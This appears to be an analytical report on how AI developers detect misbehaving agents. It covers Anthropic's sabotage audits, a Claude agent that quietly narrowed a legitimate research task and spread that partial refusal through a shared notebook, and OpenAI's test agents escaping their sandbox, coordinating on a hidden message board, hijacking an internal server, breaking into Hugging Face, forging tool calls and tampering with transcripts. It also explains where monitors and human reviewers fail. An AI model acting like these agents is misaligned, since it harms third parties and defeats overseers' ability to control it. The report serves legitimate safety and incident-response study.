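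Petri's summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but its overall reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The overall reports omitted the other two models' sabotage, and the average scores hid it. For example, if a model scores 2 out of 10 on 2,080 transcripts and 10 on another 20, those 20 raise its average only from 2.00 to about 2.08. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself, and a score for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful.

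Summaries of single transcripts were usually reliable, but summaries of many transcripts left out the most important evidence. Anthropic's offline monitor also relied on summaries of summaries in February, so a reviewer who read only the final summary could have missed a failure that an earlier one had described correctly.

Bowman's perfect score doesn't measure how often reviewers would detect containment failures. Three of the five models were saboteurs, so he was not looking for something rare. He also had many chances to catch each saboteur, because he needed only a few incriminating transcripts to identify one, while a containment failure may appear in a single run. Three saboteurs is also a very small sample. Even though he caught all three, the true miss rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. With only one auditor, the exercise also can't show whether a second person would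 have reached the same verdicts.

The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs would otherwise have been trivial to find. But they expect that a model would be much harder to catch if it only did slightly worse work, in ways that looked like honest mistakes. No single transcript would be enough to show sabotage, so an auditor might have to compare average performance across many tasks.

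Two of Anthropic's earlier exercises had more mixed results. In one, an automated auditor working alone identified the odd behaviour in 7 out of 10 models that researchers had instructed to misbehave. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which could be mistaken for a lack of ability. In the other, researchers briefly reviewed the audit results for four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that had learned to misbehave during training. They found highly concerning deception in all four, but they also found concerning behaviour, though less severe, in all four comparison models. Reviewers who find something suspicious in every model will miss little, but they need a way to tell which findings are serious.

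### Checking the monitors by hand

Anthropic also has people read transcripts to check whether its automated systems have missed anything. In its February report on sabotage risk, Anthropic says its staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts in important areas, such as training monitoring and the scoring of automated audits. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts without using a model's scores, for instance at random or by keyword search. They did not find many important misses.

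That is reassuring about common failures, but much less so about rare ones. If staff read for 30 hours at ten minutes a transcript, and chose a third of the transcripts independently of the scores, that third would be about 60 transcripts. If one transcript in a thousand contained a miss, there would be only a 6% chance that those 60 included any, and staff might still have overlooked it. Searching for the right words could greatly improve those odds, but someone has to guess the words in advance.

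People who use agents every day are another source of reports. Anthropic's employees routinely report surprising behaviour. However, Anthropic says it put only modest effort into checking how reliable these reports are, and it is not confident that it would hear about every important kind of problem. An employee who receives working code from an agent has little reason to read how the agent produced it.

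### Three days with an unread notebook

A case in Anthropic's August Risk Report shows that a plain written record can go unread for a long time when the results look normal. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, describes how researchers had several Claude agents search for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring system. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed progress mainly through the scores, datasets and summaries.

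In its chain of thought, one agent expressed unease about the task, which it described as optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and later agents followed it. The scores still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slow, opened the notebook and found that the partial refusal had spread.

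The agents did less than their instructions asked and reached nothing they shouldn't have, so this was not a containment failure. Nobody read the notebook for three days, so the case also shows little about how carefully people read. thezvi suspects a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, more than of alignment. On this view, a model that objects to a task should be free to refuse openly, but Anthropic should worry that nobody noticed for three days.

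Anthropic's risk assessment relies partly on the idea that people would notice a serious slowdown in the whole project even if they missed the individual acts that caused it. That is roughly what happened here, and three days is short compared with the months that some of the company's other failures lasted. thezvi accepts that deliberate underperformance would probably be discovered in time, but doubts that this is true of a model that simply lacks motivation. People also can't notice a slowdown unless they know how fast the work should be going.

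Watching the results may mislead staff about containment failures, because an agent that leaves its sandbox to find an answer, or borrows a credential to avoid a delay, will often finish sooner and score higher. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to understand how their test was scored. Staff who open the transcript only when progress disappoints them are least likely to read the runs in which breaking the rules worked.

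### Accepting the monitor's verdict

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated system's verdict without checking it properly. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. With agent logs, the second mistake is probably more common, since staff have little reason to open any of the thousands of runs that a monitor did not flag.

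In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong.

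When a reviewer relies on a monitor's verdict, it is easy to underestimate how many more failures will be missed, because the company still appears to have two checks. Suppose a monitor and a person would each miss 20% of failures on their own. If the person read every run without knowing the monitor's verdict, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 4%. If the person accepted the monitor's verdict, they would miss 20%, the same as the monitor alone.

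This bias makes people trust a monitor too much, which is the opposite of the distrust that builds up after many false alarms. When failures are rare, an ordinary monitor can lead to both. Nearly all the runs it clears are fine, so people may stop checking them, and nearly all its flags are false alarms, so people may start dismissing them.

One precaution is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the monitor's. But they would lose the monitor's help in finding the right passage in a long transcript, and that loss may outweigh the benefit. A better compromise might be to show them where the monitor found something but hide its explanation and score until they have decided. They would also need to read some unflagged runs. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends pulling raw outputs and logs at random rather than relying on examples a model has picked, though it notes that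 sampling can miss rare problems.

### Which remedies help

Having two people read each log, as many European breast-screening programmes do with mammograms, helps less when both readers tend to miss the same failures. If each reader misses 30% of failures and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%. But if every reader misses the same fifth of failures, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest, one reader still misses 30% and a second lowers the miss rate only to 21%.

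Having two people search together was one of the methods that failed in laboratory experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. The failure may be due more to working together than to double reading, since partners can influence each other or each leave the effort to the other. Two log reviewers should therefore work separately, preferably with different information. One could read the chain of thought while the other reads only the actions and their results.

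Short shifts reduce the problem of fading attention. Mackworth found that half-hour rests between half-hour watches largely prevented the decline. Breaks are easy to schedule, and they make sense for people who supervise agents live or read transcripts for hours. But failures remain rare, so a rested reviewer may still require too much evidence before flagging one, or stop searching too early.

The best direct evidence is for raising the prevalence, because the bursts of frequent targets increased detection. A company could get a similar effect by planting known failures among the runs its staff read. The bursts came with feedback, which log reviewers rarely get about their misses. They are more likely to hear about the false alarms they escalate, which gives them a reason to escalate less often. With planted failures, they would at least learn about some of their misses.

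The extra false alarms would add work, but possibly only a modest amount. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged runs, ten of which contain a failure, and planted cases lower their threshold from the second row of the table above to the first. They would catch about nine of the ten failures instead of seven, and send about 69 harmless runs for further investigation instead of eight. If each investigation takes an hour, that is about 30 extra hours for each additional failure caught.

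Other methods target the reviewer's motivation. Intrinsic motivation, false feedback and rewards each reduced the low-prevalence effect in experiments (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*; *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*). False feedback would be hard to sustain with professional reviewers, who would eventually find out. Rewards are more practical, but a company would have to pay reviewers for finding failures rather than closing cases, and they might go years without a real failure to find.

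## From alert to response in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems.

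OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. The incident is therefore the best public evidence on the last two stages of detection, when people recognise a failure and act on it. Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR (2026) excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes from its inquiry, so its findings can't confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided.

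### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Decision | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | An internal team | Unknown | Action |
| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research network | On-call responders | Let the evaluation continue | Action |
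| 5 July | A server outage | Incident responders | Rebuild the server, then resume evaluations | Recognition, in part |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI, as a customer | Ask whether its own data was affected | Recognition |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Incident responders | Stop the evaluation | Action, hours late |

On 26 May, agents found a way to make OpenAI's Artifactory server fetch material from the internet for them. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. That access was already a containment failure, whatever it might lead to. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was, whether it told the security staff, or what it decided. The agents kept reaching the internet through Artifactory in June, so any action the team took was not enough to stop them.

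The delay also affected later models. Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI began training another experimental model on 11 June, and that this model could read the messages earlier agents had left in Artifactory. OpenAI confirms that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the original board and the route to the internet were open. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, adds that some models earned rewards in training for completing tasks by unintended methods, which can reinforce the behaviour. Acting in May might have kept the models from learning some of the habits behind the attack, but by July it was too late to prevent this.

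On 26 June, agents taking a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The port-sweep alert came the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps the staff thought harmless activity had triggered the alert, since scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. But Artifactory was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nobody had asked the agents to attack it. On 29 June the agents used their administrator access to run commands on the server for the first time. A pause on 27 June might have prevented this, although the agents had already created administrator accounts for themselves.

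The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July, and the alert about the crash finally led to a repair. Responders investigated the next day and found the administrator accounts and the agents' add-ons. They took the server offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. If the agents had used the old server less heavily, it might not have crashed, and they might have kept control of it for longer.

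OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July with the repair in place. An agent reached the public internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times here are UTC), at most about a day after the evaluations resumed.

On-call responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this point that it existed, or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Without this information, the leaders could reasonably think that closing the known holes would solve the problem. If they had known that many agents were sharing credentials and techniques, they would have had more reason to expect another attempt by a different route.

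### From the break-in to the link

OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between 5 July and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls did block an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the blocked attempt alerted anyone, so the agent may have been able to try again without anyone knowing about the first attempt.

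Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents working from many short-lived sandboxes, apparently with software built for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison dates this contact to 16 July.) OpenAI had spent part of that month cleaning up after agents that hacked from sandboxes, so it had good reason to check whether these agents were also its own. But other organisations run such agents too, and Hugging Face had said it did not know which model was behind the attack.

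At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of the machine running one of their containers, and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which might have let the agents interfere with the tool, depending on what access the credentials gave. At 17:34, an agent also solved one of its assigned challenges.

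At that point, OpenAI still had no evidence linking the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI therefore recognised the attack only by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 17 July, the two companies could have made the link three days earlier by sharing their findings.

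In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story from 24 July, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it, a week or more after the model's first troubling behaviour. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not answer when asked what they were. OpenAI's later report supports the main claim and makes the delay look worse, because the agents reached the internet on 8 July and OpenAI did not link them to the attack until twelve days later.

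The same story describes warnings not included in OpenAI's account of the early signals. Three people told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One said that monitoring systems had become disconnected during earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish whether either was connected with the attack, and the notes may simply have been messages on the board.

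### Alerts that did not escalate at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had a harder task than OpenAI in one respect, because it had no transcripts of the agents' reasoning and did not know who was attacking. Its security tools also detected the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Signals came from several layers of its defences, including the software that watches running programs and the central system that collects security logs. But the alerts stayed at too low a priority, and nobody connected them in time to see the whole attack.

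The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command on a server there at 16:07, and at 22:43 they used a stolen credential to gain administrator control of several groups of servers. By 00:50 on Monday they were downloading source code. The last action Hugging Face recorded was at 14:14 that day, after its security team had cut off the agents' network access. The attack on its systems lasted almost 58 hours.

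Hugging Face's first disclosure describes the same detection system more favorably. It says AI-assisted triage flagged the compromise by correlating signals from the company's security data. This is compatible with the later timeline if the correlation came only after the agents had done most of the damage. A reader who saw only the disclosure might have counted the incident as a success for AI monitoring.

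The delay may have been longer because most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend response was a weakness, although the company doesn't say that alerts waited for staff to return on Monday. The agents took more than six and a half hours to get from their first command to administrator control, so a prompt page on Saturday afternoon would have left some time to stop them.

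Paging staff quickly helps only if something has already marked the signal as serious. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that staff had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, while thousands of failed attempts hid the successful route. SANS's *SEC536* describes the early reconnaissance as a series of probes, each too minor to trigger escalation.

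Judging such signals one at a time is a mistake, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose the odds that an attack is under way are one to a million, and each suspicious event is three times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day. One event raises the odds only to three to a million, so an analyst would be right to ignore it on its own. After n independent events, the odds are 3ⁿ to a million. Thirteen events bring them above 1.5 to 1, which makes an attack more likely than not.

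Many alerts are stronger evidence of an attack than one only if the events behind them are independent. A broken program that retries the same request a thousand times produces a thousand alerts, but they provide little more evidence than the first. The agents' actions were much more varied, and noze counts 7,677 of them on 11 July alone. Staff could have recognised an attack from the failed attempts, although investigators needed to identify the successful route to learn what the agents had taken.

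With decoys, defenders don't need to combine so many signals. A decoy is a fake credential or server that no legitimate user has a reason to use. If an attacker is a million times as likely as anyone else to use it, a single use brings the odds in this example to even. SANS recommends spreading decoys widely, since agents can't easily tell them from real credentials and servers. Decoys should work especially well against agents that collect every credential they find, as these did.

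Both companies failed to combine evidence they already had, which was spread across security systems at Hugging Face and across teams at OpenAI. Software can help with both problems, but OpenAI's responders had already connected the port sweep, the message board and the evaluation, and their leaders did not know about the finding.

### Was it hindsight or a failure to respond?

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin describes the same report as evidence that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Other critics had already questioned OpenAI's response. Marley Smith of the World Ethical Data Foundation, a nonprofit, asked in July whether OpenAI had left the agent unattended or had noticed it but not known how to contain it, and called both possibilities alarming. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research,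 which studies AI agents, argued that companies racing one another would not take adequate precautions without government oversight.

Smith and Ladish spoke to Satter and colleagues a month before OpenAI published its report. The report suggests that Smith was right to raise both possibilities. On 27 June OpenAI's staff noticed what the agents were doing and let them continue, but from 8 to 19 July the company apparently did not notice.

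OpenAI has a reasonable argument that the warning signs were easier to spot in hindsight, since its investigators knew the outcome, while the staff on duty saw those signs among everything else that was happening. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. To judge the decision on 27 June fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had handled that month and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's report doesn't give these figures.

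Even if nearly all of those alerts were harmless, pausing might have been the better policy. If one such alert in 200 leads to a break-in that a pause would prevent, and each pause loses a day of evaluation work, then pausing every time loses 200 days of work for each break-in prevented. That is a lot of work, but after the attack OpenAI shut down every workload that used the model family behind most of it, rebuilt part of its infrastructure and stopped all training of the main model. The calculation also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, which had no say in whether to pause.

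It is harder to argue that the signals in May and June were clear only in hindsight. The internal team had seen internet access that OpenAI's rules already forbade, and the June responders had found agents using an internal server to move through the network. Both groups could tell from this that containment had failed, even though nobody could have been expected to predict in May that agents would break into Hugging Face. The argument is stronger for 17 July, when OpenAI had to connect an attack on another company to its own agents.

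Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. If staff had paused the evaluation in June, made the same repairs and resumed two days later, the agents might have escaped a week sooner. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the evaluations off until it had secured every route out of the sandbox, or at least understood how the agents were working together. The failure to tell leaders about the message board may therefore have mattered more than the advice to let one evaluation continue.

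### One incident, several detection rates

OpenAI's record of catching the agents depends heavily on what counts as a catch. The agents' activity falls roughly into four episodes: the internet access in May, the takeover of Artifactory in June and July, the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

OpenAI eventually learned of all four cases, a detection rate of 100%. Its staff or tools detected three of them while they were under way, all except the attack on Hugging Face, for a rate of 75%. The rate is 0% if detection counts only when someone stopped the agents before they did harm. By the time staff intervened, the agents had reached the internet without permission, controlled an internal server for more than a week, taken Hugging Face's code, and read OpenAI's secrets.

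The repair on 5 July is the only debatable case. It delayed the agents by a few days but didn't stop them. Because it came before the attack on Hugging Face, someone who asked only whether OpenAI intervened in time could count it as a success. Similarly, a company that counts signals could truthfully claim to have detected the problem three times before Hugging Face lost anything.

The formula at the start combines these differences into its last factor, the chance that somebody acts on a failure once a person has recognised it. In a large company, that factor depends on several steps. The person who recognises the failure has to tell someone with the authority to act, that person has to decide to act, and the action has to work. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 70% and 60%, the last factor would be about 34% instead of the 90% in the earlier example. Staff would then successfully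 deal with about 46 of the 137 failures they recognised in that example, instead of 123.

The zero should not be applied to OpenAI's monitoring in general, since this timeline exists because the response failed. If staff had stopped another evaluation in time, there would have been no break-in to investigate and perhaps no public report. Published incidents will therefore tend to make responders look worse than they are. They also leave out failures that nobody has noticed, which has the opposite effect.

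### How OpenAI changed its response

OpenAI's changes address many of the failures on this timeline. It has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

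The pause rule is probably the most important change. It stops the evaluation unless someone can show that the alert is wrong, whereas on 27 June staff needed a good enough reason to stop it. On 19 July, staff who met these targets would have received the alert by 12:33 and paused the agents by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

It is harder to say whether the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, while the port-sweep alert came from a separate security tool. Responders who considered the port sweep benign could also have called the alert a false positive and let the run continue.

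OpenAI plans an escalation framework that should help with such cases. It will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must report, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. Both the May team and the June responders had seen behaviour of this kind. The framework will also set a response for each level of severity and specify which teams must take part and who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. If it works as intended, leaders should know about something like the message board before they approve a restart.

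Stopping the agents was also slow, even after OpenAI knew what had happened. Responders began shutting down ExploitGym on 19 July and had blocked all new launches by the next day. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down every workload using the model family behind most of the attack, but they found and stopped another version on 29 July. OpenAI is now developing tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. It is also adding decoys, sensors on individual machines, and automated tests of whether its controls work.

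These plans are more convincing than OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The port-sweep alert gave staff two weeks' warning, so lack of time was not the main problem, and an earlier page would help only if it led to a different decision. OpenAI's August report gives targets for response times but no record of how often staff meet them, and replaying old transcripts through a monitor can't measure how people respond to a page.

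The new rule could also be hard to sustain. If monitors sent ten false pages a week and staff could clear only five within 30 minutes, staff would have to interrupt work five times a week. Responders might then start dismissing doubtful alerts as false positives, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some correct flags. Someone outside the affected team should therefore check a sample of those decisions.

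## Searching old logs after an incident

OpenAI's staff had several chances to catch their agents during the incidents. Anthropic discovered its four known incidents later by searching stored transcripts, which in one case had been kept for about seven months. People who search old logs know what they are looking for and can refine the search if it fails. However, they can easily leave out relevant transcripts, and a search designed around one incident may be poor at finding other kinds.

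### From archive to confirmed case

A large search usually has four steps. The searchers define the population, meaning the transcripts in which a failure could have happened. A cheap filter, such as a text search, discards most of them. A language model reads the rest and flags the ones that look like failures, and people check those by hand. A failure has to survive every step:

P(found) = P(in the population) × P(passes the filter) × P(flagged by the model) × P(confirmed by a person)

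If the four factors were 90%, 95%, 80% and 90% (invented values), the search would find about 62% of failures. The first factor is the easiest to overlook, because a transcript missing from the list produces no visible error.

### Anthropic's first search

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day because some transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents, involving six runs. It sent notices on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

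Anthropic's search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company believed Claude could have obtained internet access. To get through them quickly, it used an agentic search, in which AI agents choose what to look for and which files to open.

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that this search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It scanned those runs and found the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine.

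The first search missed the fourth incident because the 141,006 transcripts it covered did not include that run, so a better model reading the same transcripts would have missed it too. The search did find the other three incidents now known, which account for six of the seven runs. The agent in the fourth incident reached the internet by the same route as the internal research model, whose run Anthropic found in July. A plain text search for that route would probably have found the January run if it had covered the right files.

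In an agentic search, the agents that read the transcripts may also help decide which ones to read. This can make it hard to separate coverage (which transcripts were read) from detection (whether the agents recognized incidents in them). An agent that skips a folder may produce a report that looks just as thorough. The count of 141,006 would not show missing runs either, since it included only those that Anthropic knew to search. Anthropic could check for omissions by comparing its list with a separate record of every evaluation launched, such as the bills for computing time.

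### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents launch). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

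The filter made the search affordable by cutting the number of transcripts Claude had to read from 481 million to 9.2 million. At a hypothetical price of one cent per transcript, that would reduce the cost from $4.8 million to $92,000. The filter also made failures less rare among the transcripts Claude read. The seven known runs were one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts, compared with one in 69 million of the whole archive.

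That is still extremely rare. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check, which would take three and a half years at 50 a week. Reducing the false alarms to about nine would require an error rate of one in a million. A search this large therefore needs either an extraordinarily accurate model or another step that discards most of its flags.

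The wider search included many kinds of activity that the first search had left out, so it is much less likely that another large set of relevant runs went unsearched. But searching transcripts cannot cover agents whose activity the company never logged, like those that deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster.

Finding the four incidents Anthropic already knew about is weak evidence of how well the search detects others. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, the search could still miss up to 53% of incidents, at 95% confidence. The true rate could be even higher, because Anthropic knew about the four when it designed the search, and a sensible designer would adjust a filter until it caught the known cases. Finding them again therefore mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

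Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Claude identified the incident in the wider search, most likely because it had a more specific question to answer. A reviewing model can often determine from tool call results whether a run reached real outside systems, regardless of whether the agent treated them as real.

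### Failures that a search for internet access would miss

A filter for public addresses suits the four known incidents, because in each one an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. It would be much worse at finding an agent that broke into other machines on a company's internal network, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over Artifactory. It also wouldn't reliably catch an agent that searched a computer's memory for passwords, because the transcript might contain no outside address. The filter could also miss an address that an agent's script reads from a file and never displays.

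Suppose an archive contains ten failures of a familiar kind and ten of an unfamiliar kind, and a search detects 95% of the familiar failures and 5% of the unfamiliar ones. On average, it finds 9.5 familiar failures and 0.5 unfamiliar ones. The searchers could easily conclude that the unfamiliar kind hardly ever happens.

Anthropic reported no other cases as serious as the four, but there may also have been milder containment failures, such as an agent reaching an outside system and doing nothing harmful there.

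A filter for signs of internet access can flag too many runs when agents are allowed to use the internet. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic says the institute's report, published on 4 August, concerned Claude Mythos 5, which testers had deliberately given live internet access. The filter would presumably have flagged nearly every run, harmless or not. To find the unauthorised actions, a reviewer would have to compare what each agent did with what the testers had permitted.

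Reading all 122 runs is practical. At 50 a week, it would take staff two and a half weeks, and they might notice a kind of failure that nobody had thought to search for. But a set this small gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, between about 4% and 15%, and is almost useless for finding rare events. If one run in 23,500 contained a break-in, as in Anthropic's July search, the chance of finding one among 122 runs would be only 0.5%. A filtered search of a huge archive complements this reading because it can find rare failures of a kind that somebody already has in mind.

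### How METR tested whether its records were complete

METR's inquiry at OpenAI started from a known incident, and the difficulty was establishing how much of it the records captured. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. METR reconstructed its set of 70,000 messages and files from 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. Most of those entries were fragments of files.

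METR checked the transcripts against a second record of the same events, the message board. It drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the point where each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Because the sample was so small, six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25%. It concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

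METR had already asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to continue without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting everything would have taken a long time. After OpenAI's own test confirmed how much was missing, OpenAI invited METR back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI selected these with a simple text search for the message board's location.

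METR repeated its test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts:

| Result of the search | Messages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent or script probably responsible, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity, because some end early and others lost passages when an agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) reset to an earlier state.

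This is a good method, and other companies could adapt it. For example, they could draw a random sample of connections from a network log and try to trace each one to a transcript. Every connection they can't trace points to a gap in the transcripts, even if they don't know what the unrecorded agent was doing.

This method can reveal a gap in one record only if the other record covers it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, and METR studied those that used the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records without changing the test's result. METR found agents communicating elsewhere, including through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, but believes this was a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI also didn't copy the board until 20 July, after agents had gained the kind of access that could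 have let them delete messages. METR thinks significant deletions are unlikely but can't rule them out.

The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance by asking its computer for the date. It tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The known times tended to cluster together, so the estimates are probably less reliable where known times are sparse. Errors in these estimates would affect any measure of how quickly staff could have responded.

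OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the message boards that agents had used since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and possible break-ins at unrelated organisations. A nearly complete record of this period therefore provides no evidence of how many other incidents there were.

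### When the investigators are also AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. By the third visit, METR had permission to process 400 million tokens a minute. It ran twelve sweeps of the full set, each for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. In each sweep, the model went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote up its conclusions.

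METR could not have read all the logs itself, and the agents it delegated the reading to still produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR did not have time to absorb much of what they wrote on several of the sweeps, including one for attempts to evade automated security checks.

An early sweep for deception also missed the forged tool calls in the transcripts. METR added a sweep specifically for tampering only after it discovered the forgeries while following up other results. The new sweep led METR to at least 96 transcripts with successful forgeries. This count is a minimum because the sweep missed several cases that METR knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

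The wording of a question could also change the answer a lot. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser definitions gave around 50%. When METR looked for agents that had considered warning a human, the model returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

METR gives several examples of its analysis agents being unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and labelled it a diagnostic test. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.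 When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR also risked being deceived, because it was using GPT-5.6 Sol to help investigate an attack in which about 5% of the agents ran on that same model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them. Using another developer's model for some of the work would have reduced this risk, but not the risk of ordinary mistakes.

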